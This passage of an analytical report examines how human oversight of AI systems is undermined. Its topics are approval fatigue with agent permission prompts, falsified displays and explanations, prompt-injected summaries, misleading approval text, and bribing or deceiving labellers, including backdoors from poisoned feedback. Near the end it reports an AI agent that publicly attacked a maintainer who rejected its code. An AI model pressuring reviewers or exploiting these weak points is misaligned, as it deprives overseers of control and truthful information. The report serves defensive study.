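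Requiring users to type the code matters because they can tap "approve" without comparing anything. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested a weaker design in which the phone and the login screen both display a code and the user taps "approve" if they match. Each of the 65 participants completed 24 logins, some of them under attack. They approved more than 95% of legitimate logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones, and longer codes made no significant difference. If participants had needed to type the code from their own screen, it would not have matched the attacker's login, so even careless users would have been protected.

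An attacker could still defeat number matching by posing as IT support and telling the contractor which number to enter. CISA therefore calls number matching an interim measure and recommends phishing-resistant MFA, which is designed to withstand that kind of trick.

Number matching also solves only part of the problem for AI agents. It can prove that a request belongs to a session the user started. But when a user's own agent asks to delete a folder, she usually knows where the request came from, and she still needs to know whether the deletion is safe.

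### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask its user before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue". A later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a figure of 97%.

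A high approval rate does not by itself prove careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 deserve refusal. A careful user who refuses only those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, but the second user will stop only about one of the requests that deserve refusal.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. This may be true, but plans also give users more to disagree with. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, but she has little reason to reject a command to run the usual tests. Rejection rates for plans and commands could therefore differ even if she read both with equal care.

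A better way to measure how carefully people review requests is to plant some that deserve refusal and count how often people refuse them. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that could never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

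Developers might take more care with their own code than the testers did in a test environment, where a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the classifier would replace routine human approval by default. Even so, the catch rate is so low that relying on approval requests to stop a dangerous command would be unwise.

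The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit, tiredness and the prevalence effect could each explain this decline. *Exploring Phone-Based Authentication Vulnerabilities in Single Sign-On Systems*, by Tolbert, Hess and colleagues, cites earlier research in which repeated warnings and confirmations desensitised people. The prevalence effect could apply because a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the testers who clicked fastest got through the most requests, some of the decline may reflect differences between people.

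Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because it covers only flagged sessions, a model graded them, and the users of each mode may have been doing different work.

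Approval rates leave out the requests that people have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. An attacker could benefit even if nobody ever approved a dangerous request by mistake, because a user who has turned requests off won't see the dangerous ones.

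Code reviewers face a similar problem with finished work. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer of the financial technology company Infineo, says his company's coding agents can generate dozens of proposed changes a day. He expects someone will eventually approve a batch just to get through it, and he considers overwhelmed reviewers a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than agents that manipulate reviewers. This is one executive's opinion, but the trade-off he describes is the same as in the bank's queue, where reviewers can skim everything or leave some of it unread.

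None of these is a documented case of someone deliberately flooding the overseers of an AI system. The requests in Anthropic's data and the code changes at Infineo came from ordinary work, and the Uber attacker flooded someone with login requests. But the Uber case shows that attackers will use the technique when they need someone's approval, and some threat catalogues already list overloaded reviewers as a target. An attacker who can influence what an agent reads might be able to make it request approval far more often. An attacker could also wait until reviewers are already behind and then submit one harmful change, without causing an unusual flood that someone might notice.

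## How can a screen mislead the person who relies on it?

Overseers rarely observe a system directly. They rely on gauges, lists, scores and messages, and they can judge well only if these have display integrity, meaning that they match the system's real state or the action that will follow. An attacker who controls the display can mislead even a rested and suspicious overseer, so he doesn't need to tire her or flood her with more than she can check closely.

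### Stuxnet's false readings

The best-known attack of this kind, Stuxnet, did not involve AI. This computer worm, which came to light in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems expert Langner (2013) found two attack routines in the worm. Both were designed to damage the rotors of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. One raised the gas pressure, and the other changed the rotors' speed.

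The pressure attack took over the controllers that read the plant's pressure sensors and operated its valves. The malicious code recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop during the attack. The control-room screens therefore suggested normal operation, which left operators "oblivious to the worm's destructive actions", according to Communications of the ACM. The plant's own control program kept running on the same false values, and any alarm software that used them would have stayed silent.

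The operators could no longer tell what the plant was doing. They also lost some control over it, because the malicious code now stood between the plant's control program and the valves. A second screen would not have helped if it took its data from the same controllers, but a separately wired pressure gauge might have.

The operators at Natanz also had an innocent explanation for any damage they noticed. The monitoring screen showed each running centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a grey dot. According to Langner, Iran's centrifuges broke down so often that grey dots were normal. He also cautions that the outcome at Natanz is unclear, because nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The case is therefore good evidence that someone built a false display for a real plant, but weaker evidence of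 how much damage the display hid.

### How MITRE classifies attacks on an operator's view

MITRE ATT&CK, an older relative of the AI catalogue MITRE ATLAS, records how attackers behave against conventional computer systems. Its section on industrial control systems includes four techniques that affect what the operator can see. An attacker can falsify the information that reaches the operator (*Manipulation of View*, 2020), block it temporarily (*Denial of View*, 2020), cut it off until someone restores it at the equipment itself (*Loss of View*, 2020), or silence only the warnings (*Alarm Suppression*, 2020).

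MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists version 20, from October 2026, as the current version of the catalogue. That version defines Loss of View and Alarm Suppression in these terms, and version 19, from April, defines the other two the same way. The last column of the table gives invented counterparts in AI-enabled systems.

| Technique | Industrial example | Possible counterpart with AI |
|---|---|---|
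| Manipulation of View | Stuxnet replayed old sensor values | A summary of a patient's record omits an allergy |
| Denial of View | In the Maroochy Water Breach in Australia, the attacker temporarily shut an investigator out of the network | A monitoring page stops loading while an agent changes payment records |
| Loss of View | In 2026, an attacker changed passwords on controllers at US water utilities, which could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers | An attacker wipes an agent's activity log and disables further logging |
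| Alarm Suppression | The Maroochy attacker stopped alarm reports from reaching the central computer | A harmful post gets a low risk score and never reaches a content reviewer |

An operator whose screen goes blank knows that she can't see the equipment and can send someone to look at it, but a false view gives her no reason to do so. MITRE warns that a manipulated view can also lead operators to issue commands that introduce faults or catastrophic failures.

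Alarm suppression can be just as hard to notice, because the rest of the display may be accurate. MITRE describes two aims: to stop an alarm from being raised, and to stop people from responding to one. A defender may be able to detect the second by looking for alarms that the system lists as acknowledged or suppressed although no operator did either. The same check would work for a fraud team's alerts, provided that the attacker can't also edit the record of what the reviewers did.

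MITRE recommends countering manipulation of view with digital signatures or similar checks on messages, and with a separate channel for validating the data. Signatures would reveal that a reading had been altered on its way to the screen. But Stuxnet falsified values inside the controller, which would have signed the false readings too. A separate channel protects better in that case, as long as its data comes from a different source.

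### Displays that an AI system writes

An engineer can check a pressure gauge against another gauge because both should show the same physical quantity, but much of what an AI system displays has no single correct value. A summary of a 40-page record has to leave most of it out, and a ranking of flagged posts has to put something last. An attacker can therefore mislead an overseer without putting a false statement on her screen. For example, he might get the post he wants to protect ranked so low that reviewers never reach it.

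Confidence scores and explanations are also part of the display, and they affect how closely an overseer checks the output. A doctor who sees "97% confident" beside a diagnosis will probably spend less time checking it than one who sees "55% confident". An agent's description of its next action may matter even more, since it can be the only thing a user reads before clicking "allow".

Stuxnet's makers had to break into industrial controllers to create their false readings. When an AI model summarises a supplier's email, instructions hidden in the email may change the summary. If they do, the attacker has falsified the display without tampering with the screen, the network or the server. Asking the model to explain its summary is a poor check, because whatever influenced the summary may also influence the explanation.

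### Falsified explanations

Before chatbots were in common use, researchers showed that explanations could be falsified. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues attacked two popular tools that estimate which features of a case led to a model's decision. Both tools feed the model many altered versions of the case and observe how its output changes. These versions often look unlike real data, so a model can treat them differently. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated (by race, for example) on real cases but not on the altered ones. The tools then named harmless features as the main reasons for the decisions.

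In that scenario, the attacker is the model's owner, who misleads an auditor or customer trying to find out whether the model is fair. The result is old for a fast-moving field. It concerns tools that probe a classifier from outside, not chatbots, which write their explanations in prose.

Image analysts depend on another kind of explanation, a map that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the model. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) notes that people generally can't detect adversarial images and so rely on these maps to make the tampering visible. But Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can also alter the map without changing the model's answer. A manipulated map hides traces of the attacker-induced wrong answer that an unaltered map might reveal.

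Dombrowski and colleagues later proposed ways to make explanation maps more robust. McCoppin and colleagues think the problem remains when analysts use traditional techniques or look at unfamiliar kinds of objects. They suggest comparing the map with a prediction of where a person would look, since a mismatch might indicate tampering, but concede that models of human attention can also be attacked. Their short paper proposes research and reports no results from analysts, so it doesn't show how often a false map would change someone's decision. The 2026 experiment on persuasive explanations described earlier tested people, but used written explanations and ratings of trust.

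### The person as part of the protocol

An approval request has display integrity if the system executes the action that the person approved. This can fail because the request misdescribes the action or because the action changes after approval. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx have shown that approval requests in coding agents can misdescribe the action.

Security engineers had a method for finding this sort of gap long before coding agents existed. A security protocol is a fixed sequence of messages between computers, such as the exchange that sets up a secure connection to a bank's website. Engineers traditionally analysed the messages and assumed that the user would do her part, such as checking the site's name. In 2007 Carl Ellison proposed analysing the whole "ceremony", which includes the user as a node alongside the computers.

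*Towards a multidisciplinary framework for the design and analysis* explains that the channels between nodes in a ceremony include speech and user interfaces as well as networks. This makes assumptions about the user an explicit part of the model, so an analyst can question them. For example, Ellison expected people to compare values incompletely, as participants often did in Jubur and colleagues' login experiment.

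Suppose an agent asks its user for permission to delete a folder. A conventional analysis might check that the click came from the right user and that the command reached the operating system unaltered. A ceremony analysis also covers the agent's message to the user, and the analyst has to write down why she can rely on that message. If the agent writes the message itself, she can rely on it only by assuming that the agent is working properly, which is what the approval was meant to check.

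Later researchers developed the idea further. *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* models layers ranging from the computer network to society, and includes users whose beliefs and culture may expose them to different kinds of social engineering. *Nothing is Out-of-Band* offers a formal framework for specifying ceremonies and demonstrates it on a short voting procedure. Such models can expose an unsafe assumption about a person, but experiments are still needed to find out how often real people violate it.

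### Consent integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, June 2026) precisely defines what an agent's approval request should guarantee. The definition adapts a principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires the document on the screen to match the one that the signature covers. Hardware wallets, small devices for authorising cryptocurrency payments, follow a similar principle by showing the payment details on their own screen, out of reach of malware on the computer.

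An AI agent makes this harder in two ways. The program that writes the description is the one that may be compromised, and the real action is a low-level command that something has to translate into terms a person can understand. Weng defines consent integrity by four conditions:

- **Truthful rendering:** a trusted component outside the agent derives the description from the action itself.
- **Faithfulness:** the description includes the facts that matter for security, such as whether the action sends data over the network, reads passwords or destroys files irreversibly.
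- **Trusted path:** the agent cannot draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer the request itself.
- **Binding to execution:** no other action can run under the approval.

No program can correctly interpret every possible command, so nobody can fully satisfy the faithfulness condition. Weng's achievable version requires the trusted component to report every relevant fact it can reliably extract. If the component can't classify something, it must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The goal is to have no "silent approval bypasses", in which a security-relevant action runs without the component reporting the relevant fact or giving a warning.

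The design puts a mediator between the agent and the computer. The mediator intercepts each action and works out its effects, reading any local script that the action would run and tracking where the agent's files came from. It lets an action through without a prompt if it can establish that the action is harmless. Otherwise it shows the user its own description of the action, along with the agent's account, which it labels as untrusted. Once the user approves, the mediator computes a digital fingerprint of the action and blocks anything with a different fingerprint.

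Weng calls the paper a "first formulation and proof-of-concept", not a complete production system. The prototype, about 500 lines of Python, implements the analysis, the description and the fingerprint check. It assumes that the agent can't bypass the mediator or interfere with the approval screen. These are large assumptions, because without them the agent could run a command that the mediator never checks, or approve its own request.

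Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands written by other people. One documents ways to abuse ordinary programs, and the other gives examples of their normal use. The percentages in the first row of this table follow from the published counts and rates.

| Prototype's response | 1,330 abusive commands | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
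| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abuses, but in two thirds of those cases it warned only that it could not inspect the command. It gave the same warning for most ordinary commands, so a user who saw it would have little reason to refuse the command. A prompt that named a specific danger was more useful, since it appeared more than three times as often for abuses as for ordinary commands.

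The prototype also let through a larger share of the abuses than of the ordinary commands, because the two collections cover different programs. The prototype keeps a list of trusted programs, and every abuse it missed used one of them. The ordinary commands came from 6,503 programs, most of which are not on the list. Developers probably use a few familiar programs far more often than that collection suggests, so the 87% may overstate how many warnings they would see in practice.

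Weng considers the trust list the central problem. A shorter list would catch more abuse but prompt the user more often, causing the same fatigue as a flood of requests. Better analysis can reduce both missed abuse and prompts to some extent. Adding rules for some dangerous actions the prototype had overlooked cut missed abuses from 15% to 10%.

The prototype did better on 22 malicious cases written for the study, missing none of them. A system that relied on the agent's description approved all 22. The prototype also refused all three actions that had changed after approval. Weng tells readers to trust the 10% figure instead, because the same person wrote the prototype and these cases. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own test set while missing common abuses.

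These tests used no live commercial agents or human participants. Consent integrity guarantees that the description is accurate, but a user may still misunderstand it or approve it out of habit.

### Is a false approval text a product flaw?

According to Weng, the vendors that received the Checkmarx report said the problem was outside their current threat models, which set out the attacks a product is supposed to withstand. In effect, they were saying that the report did not describe a vulnerability they needed to fix.

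The user arguably accepted this risk. An attacker first has to influence the agent, often through material the user chose to give it, such as a stranger's code. She also decided how much of her computer the agent could reach. If she runs a stranger's program and it deletes her files, few people would blame the maker of her operating system. Once an attacker controls the agent, she shouldn't trust anything it writes, and limiting what it can do is a more dependable protection. Weng's test results partly support this view, because they show how hard it is to describe every command accurately without giving the user too many warnings.

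On the other side, an approval request exists for when the agent is about to do something it shouldn't. If the request's text is reliable only while the agent is behaving well, it fails when the user needs it. It is also unclear whether the user meaningfully accepted the risk. She may have agreed to let the agent read untrusted files, but she approved one action and got another, and nothing in the product showed her the difference.

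The second argument is stronger when a vendor presents approval as a safeguard. The user's choice of files may explain how the attacker reached the agent, but not why the safeguard failed. The vendor's position is easier to defend if the product shows the full command, warns that the description may be false and makes it simple to run the agent in isolation, although seeing the full command is little help to someone who can't understand it. As long as vendors leave this problem out of their threat models, companies that use these agents should treat approval text as unverified until something outside the agent has checked it.

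## How are labellers and content reviewers deceived, bribed or threatened?

An attacker who can't falsify what an overseer sees on screen may still be able to change her instructions, bribe her or threaten her. Labellers and content reviewers are especially vulnerable to these methods because of how companies organise their work.

Technology companies often buy labelling and moderation from outside suppliers, which recruit workers abroad or online. A labeller may know a project only by its code name, and the company that trains the model may never learn who she is. She has little basis for judging whether a message really comes from the client. Many labellers also earn a fixed amount per item, so stopping to question an odd instruction costs them money.

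Labellers and content reviewers follow written guidelines for hard cases, such as whether a joke about violence counts as a threat. An attacker who steals a copy learns how borderline cases are decided, and one who can alter the guidelines can change everyone's decisions. High turnover also helps attackers, because newcomers don't know which requests are unusual and former workers remember the procedures. Some reviewers also use internal tools that display private data or control accounts, so criminals may approach them for reasons unrelated to AI.

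Some labellers are experts who are neither anonymous nor badly paid. The start-up Mercor recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature to help produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A specialist may have more to lose by taking a bribe, but her mistakes are harder to catch because few other people can tell whether her answers are right.

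### Misleading items and false instructions

An attacker can get a wrong label from an honest worker by giving her an item she is likely to misjudge. Suppose labellers compare chatbot answers that draw on web pages. The attacker publishes a page with a plausible but false claim about a medicine, and one of the answers repeats it. That answer looks better informed, so a labeller without medical training may well prefer it. In the experiment on persuasive explanations described earlier, people trusted wrong answers about biology and medicine slightly more than correct ones.

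Some poisoned data harms the model without misleading the labeller. Ditz and colleagues describe attackers who insert hidden triggers into training data, such as a pattern of pixels too faint to see, so that the model misbehaves whenever a trigger appears. This attack targets only the model, unless it relies on the labeller choosing the wrong label.

A false instruction can do more damage than a misleading item because it affects every item it covers. The attacker might pose as a team leader or client and announce that a certain kind of post no longer breaks the rules. Ditz and colleagues give similar examples for overseers of a running system. A fake technician from the AI provider tells them that certain notifications are a bug, or a fake manager says they aren't critical. The overseers then ignore real warnings while believing that they are following procedure.

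A reviewer deceived by a fake rule change has lost epistemic access, because what she believes about the system is false. If she doubts the instruction but obeys because it seems to come from someone senior, she has lost some self-control too. Workers need a way to check rule changes with someone other than the sender. Telling them to be suspicious of unexpected changes would not help much, since genuine changes are often unexpected.

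### Bribes at Coinbase and Meta

The best-documented recent case of bribery at an outsourcing supplier involved customer support, so it is only an analogy for AI-enabled review. *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), published by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, reports that criminals "bribed and recruited" overseas support agents to steal customer data. The criminals wanted to use the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their funds.

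Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, traced part of the theft of Coinbase customer data to a service centre in Indore, India, run by the outsourcing company TaskUs. TaskUs said it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information. It believed that a wider criminal campaign had recruited them and affected other suppliers to the same client. The thieves took the data of more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former support agent had been arrested in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

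One source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. At those wages, a bribe worth a year's pay would cost at most $8,400, while the criminals demanded $20 million from Coinbase. Low pay makes bribes cheap, but that doesn't mean most low-paid workers would take one. TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore but mentioned only two thieves among them.

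None of these agents was judging an AI's output, but the same method could work against labellers. An attacker would again need only to find a worker at a supplier, contact her privately and offer her more than she earns. He would gain less, however, because a wrong label is useful only if it changes how a model behaves, whereas a stolen customer record is useful immediately. Bribing a content reviewer gets results sooner than bribing a labeller, because a single decision can keep a fraudulent advertisement online.

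According to Dawn's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for improperly taking over users' accounts, in some cases allegedly for bribes. They had used "Oops", an internal system that let staff help people they knew who were locked out of their accounts. Hackers paid some workers thousands of dollars, according to documents cited in Panorama.am's *Meta reportedly fired employees for hijacking user accounts* (2022).

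This case is also an analogy, because it concerned account recovery rather than the review of AI decisions. Some of those fired were contracted security guards who had access to the tool. Companies that want to know whom an attacker might bribe should therefore list everyone whose login can change an outcome, including people who aren't employed as reviewers.

### Facebook's exposed moderators

Facebook accidentally revealed the names of content reviewers to administrators of groups they had policed. In October 2016 it added an activity log for groups. When a reviewer banned one of a group's administrators, a bug could record the reviewer's identity in the log, where the remaining administrators could see it. According to The Register's *Oops! Facebook outed its antiterror cops whilst they banned admins* (2017), the bug affected about 1,000 workers, including around 40 in a counter-terrorism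 unit in Dublin. Facebook noticed it in early November and fixed it two weeks later.

One Facebook content reviewer, an Iraqi-born Irish citizen, discovered that seven people associated with a terrorist group he had banned had viewed his profile. He told the Guardian that he left his job and went into hiding in Eastern Europe (Jenkins, 2017, *Facebook Accidentally Leaked the Identities of Its Content Moderators to Suspected Terrorists*). He later filed a legal claim for psychological damage against Facebook and the recruitment company that had contracted him. Facebook reportedly offered the workers most at risk a monitored home alarm and transport to work.

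The Guardian reported that suspected terrorists had probably viewed six workers' profiles. According to the Associated Press' *Facebook bug may have exposed moderators to extremists* (2017), Facebook said it had no evidence of threats to anyone affected and had not found any views by suspected Islamic State members. The second statement does not cover other groups, and Jenkins notes that the moderator also mentioned groups with suspected ties to Hezbollah and the Kurdistan Workers' Party.

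This case is the closest of the three to AI-enabled review, because the people affected decided what could stay on the platform. But Facebook did not tell The Register whether automated moderation had flagged any of the groups. The exposure was also accidental, and nobody has shown that an extremist used it to threaten a reviewer. Still, the case shows that fear can drive a reviewer out of the job without a threat. A reviewer who stays may start to avoid banning dangerous people. She then lacks self-control in the sense used earlier, even if she judges every case correctly.

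Facebook responded by creating administrative accounts with no link to workers' personal profiles. Hiding reviewers' identities makes them harder to threaten or bribe, because an attacker first has to find out who they are. But anonymity within a company makes workers easier to deceive, since a worker who has never met her manager can't easily recognise an impostor. A supplier can hide workers' names from the public and still make sure the workers know whom to ask about an instruction.

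### Attackers who take the job themselves

An attacker can also become a labeller. Suppliers that need hundreds of remote workers quickly may screen them with little more than an identity document and an online test. The attacker can apply under their own name, use a stolen identity or take over an approved worker's account.

Ditz and colleagues mention a malicious actor who takes a job as an overseer and then deliberately undermines safety. They also consider more influential insiders, who could understaff the oversight team or create a "culture of fear" that discourages people from doing their duty. A corrupt manager at a labelling supplier could do something similar without corrupting any workers, by rewarding speed so heavily that nobody reads items properly.

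Infiltration avoids the main risk of bribery, which is that the worker refuses and reports the offer. But an infiltrator has to do a lot of ordinary work well enough to keep the job, and he usually can't choose which items he receives. He could run several accounts to make it more likely that he receives the items he wants, which would also let him vote more than once on the same item.

### Mass false reporting

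Content reviewers mostly judge cases that users have reported or automated systems have flagged. An organised group can abuse user reports to decide what reviewers look at. It may want to get a journalist's harmless posts removed, or to fill the queue so that reviewers reach its own harmful posts late.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes a harmless post 5% of the time. If a group reported one such post 20 times, and each report went to a different reviewer whose errors were independent of the others', the chance of at least one wrongful removal would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. A platform can prevent this by merging reports about the same post into one case. The group could then report 100 harmless posts by one journalist and expect about five wrongful removals, which might be enough to get her account suspended.

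The error rate may also rise above 5%. A reviewer who sees that 500 people have reported a post as extremist may read an ambiguous sentence less charitably. A platform could hide the number of reports from her, but if it still used that number to order the queue, the group would control which posts she sees first.

### How a wrong label reaches the model

Labels affect a chatbot through a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers train the reward model on labellers' comparisons of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A wrong comparison slightly shifts the reward model's predictions, including those for similar answers that no labeller has seen.

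One wrong label among many thousands usually has little effect. Wrong labels matter more if they all err in the same direction and concern a topic with few other examples. If a training set contains 40 comparisons about a rare medicine, mislabelling 20 of them could leave the reward model with no useful signal about that medicine, while barely changing the error rate across the whole set.

Content reviewers' decisions can also affect a model if the platform uses them to retrain its automated filter. A bribed reviewer who approves a scam then both keeps the post up and trains the filter to accept similar ones. Wrong labels in a test set don't change the model, but they can make a faulty one look sound to the people deciding whether to release it.

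### What majority voting can prevent

Suppliers can reduce errors by having several people label the same item and keeping the majority answer. Suppose three labellers choose between two labels, and each errs independently 5% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

Suppose an attacker has corrupted one of the three labellers, who always mislabels the items the attacker cares about. The vote on those items is wrong if at least one of the two honest labellers also errs, which happens in 1 − 0.95² = 9.8% of cases. If the attacker has corrupted two labellers, the vote is always wrong. The table also shows the results for five labellers.

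| On the target items | Wrong majority, three labellers | Wrong majority, five labellers |
|---|---|---|
| All honest, with independent errors | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One corrupted | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| Two corrupted | 100% | 14.3% |
| Three corrupted | 100% | 100% |
| All follow the same false instruction | 100% | 100% |

Having more labellers vote on each item makes bribery harder, especially if the supplier assigns them at random from a large pool. Suppose an attacker has bribed five of 100 labellers, and the supplier picks three for each item. At least two of the five will be assigned to a given target item only about 0.6% of the time. Including honest labellers' mistakes, the vote on target items will be wrong about 2.6% of the time, so the five bribes have only a modest effect.

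Assigning tasks to labellers at random does not protect against a false instruction that reaches the whole pool. A single corrupted labeller normally produces a split vote, which the supplier can send for another check. But labellers who all follow the same false rule agree with each other, so a supplier that treats agreement as a sign of quality may trust their labels more than usual.

Misleading items cause a milder version of the same problem. If an item fools each labeller 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, slightly worse than asking one person. Voting helps only when each labeller is more likely to be right than wrong.

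A corrupted labeller is also hard to identify from her overall record. If she deliberately mislabels ten target items in a batch of 1,000 and errs 5% of the time on the rest, she will make about 60 mistakes instead of 50. Roughly one honest labeller in 12 would make at least that many by chance. Planted items with known answers would reveal her only if they resembled the target items.

### Studies of poisoned human feedback

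Researchers who study poisoned human feedback usually treat the labeller as the attacker. For example, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a malicious labeller who marks harmful answers as preferable when a request contains a secret word. Anyone who later uses that word can bypass the model's safety training. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive training.

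This approach is useful for measuring how many bad labels a model can tolerate, but it doesn't address how an outsider would obtain them. If 100 labellers split the work equally and each item gets one label, 5% bad labels could mean five people who mislabel everything or 100 people who each mislabel one item in 20. Getting five people to mislabel everything would require bribes or infiltration, and repeated checks might well expose such poor work. The errors spread across all 100 could come from one false instruction, if it gave honest people a believable reason to prefer the wrong answers.

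Treating the labeller as the attacker also affects which defences researchers consider. The natural response to a malicious labeller is to detect and remove her. But if someone has deceived or threatened her, the attacker can do the same to her replacement, and she may be the person best placed to explain what happened.

### Why are there so few public cases?

There appears to be no public case of anyone deceiving, bribing or threatening labellers to corrupt an AI model. The closest from 2025–2026 is the theft of data from Mercor. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting applications to AI services. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts, an intruder used the code to enter some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. Lapsus$, the group Uber blamed for its 2022 breach, claimed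 to have taken Mercor's data, as Nolan reports.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a much larger loss, based partly on court filings and the hackers' own claims. The thieves may have taken the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, as well as video interviews, identity documents and AI companies' labelling protocols. Meta paused its work with Mercor, as a spokesman confirmed in a news report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

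The intruders got in through software, and neither Mercor's letter nor the press reports mention altered labels or attempts to recruit experts. But the stolen material could help an attacker with most of the methods above. Names and addresses would identify people to bribe or threaten, identity documents could help an impostor get hired, and genuine labelling protocols would make false instructions more convincing.

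Disclosure rules may partly explain why no clearer case is public. Companies have to notify people when thieves take their personal data, which is why Mercor wrote to its experts and Coinbase to its customers. A corrupted label exposes no personal data, so these rules would not require a company to disclose it. The company might not even know, because a label bought with a bribe looks the same as an honest mistake. If a supplier did find out, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and its contract with the client might forbid disclosure.

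Attackers may also have had little reason to corrupt labels. The criminals who bribed Coinbase's support agents could use the stolen records at once, whereas someone who corrupts labels has to wait for a new model and can't be sure it will behave as he wants. He may find it cheaper to publish misleading web pages and hope they end up in the training data. If money is the motive, bribery of content reviewers is therefore likely to be discovered before bribery of labellers.

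## Can an AI agent pressure a human reviewer?

An AI agent that needs a person's approval can earn it with good work, or it can try to sway the person through argument, false identities or public criticism. In two incidents in 2026, agents used such tactics on volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer is an unusual overseer because he never agreed to supervise the agent, which a stranger started. He can reject the agent's code but can't switch it off.

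### The XZ Utils backdoor

People used similar pressure before AI agents did. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected computers. A contributor known as Jia Tan had added it after more than two years of apparently useful work on the project.

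Jia Tan first needed the trust of Lasse Collin, who had long maintained XZ mostly alone. In 2022, accounts under other names complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that he had long-term mental health problems. Over the following months, he gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including for releases. The complaining accounts had almost no other presence online, so investigators suspect that they were part of the same campaign. Nobody has proved this or publicly established who Jia Tan was.

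If the accounts were fake, they weakened two of the conditions for effective oversight. They weakened self-control by putting more strain on a tired man, and epistemic access by making one party's wishes look like the opinion of several users. But the campaign required somebody to write real code and keep up a false identity for years. An AI agent could do much of that work cheaply.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

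Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) for a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), the request responded to a task labelled as a good first issue for new contributors. Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the task was for humans and that the account's website described MJ Rathbun as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through a computer and online accounts.

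The agent then published a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and prejudice, and linked to the post in the pull request discussion. According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, the agent complained that matplotlib had welcomed a 25% speed improvement from Shambaugh but not its own 36% improvement. A day later the agent published an apology, saying it had crossed a line.

The attack did not change the decision. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. He had also prepared this task to teach newcomers, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

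The post had more success with onlookers. Shambaugh says about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how such an attack could work without persuading the reviewer. As with Facebook's exposed moderators, fear alone could make a volunteer give in or quit.

### Did the agent act on its own?

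The pull request, the attack and the apology are all on the public record. It is less certain who set the attack in motion.

The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The regular activity does strongly suggest that a program was running the account, but a person could have sent the program an instruction during those eight hours, and the public activity would have looked the same.

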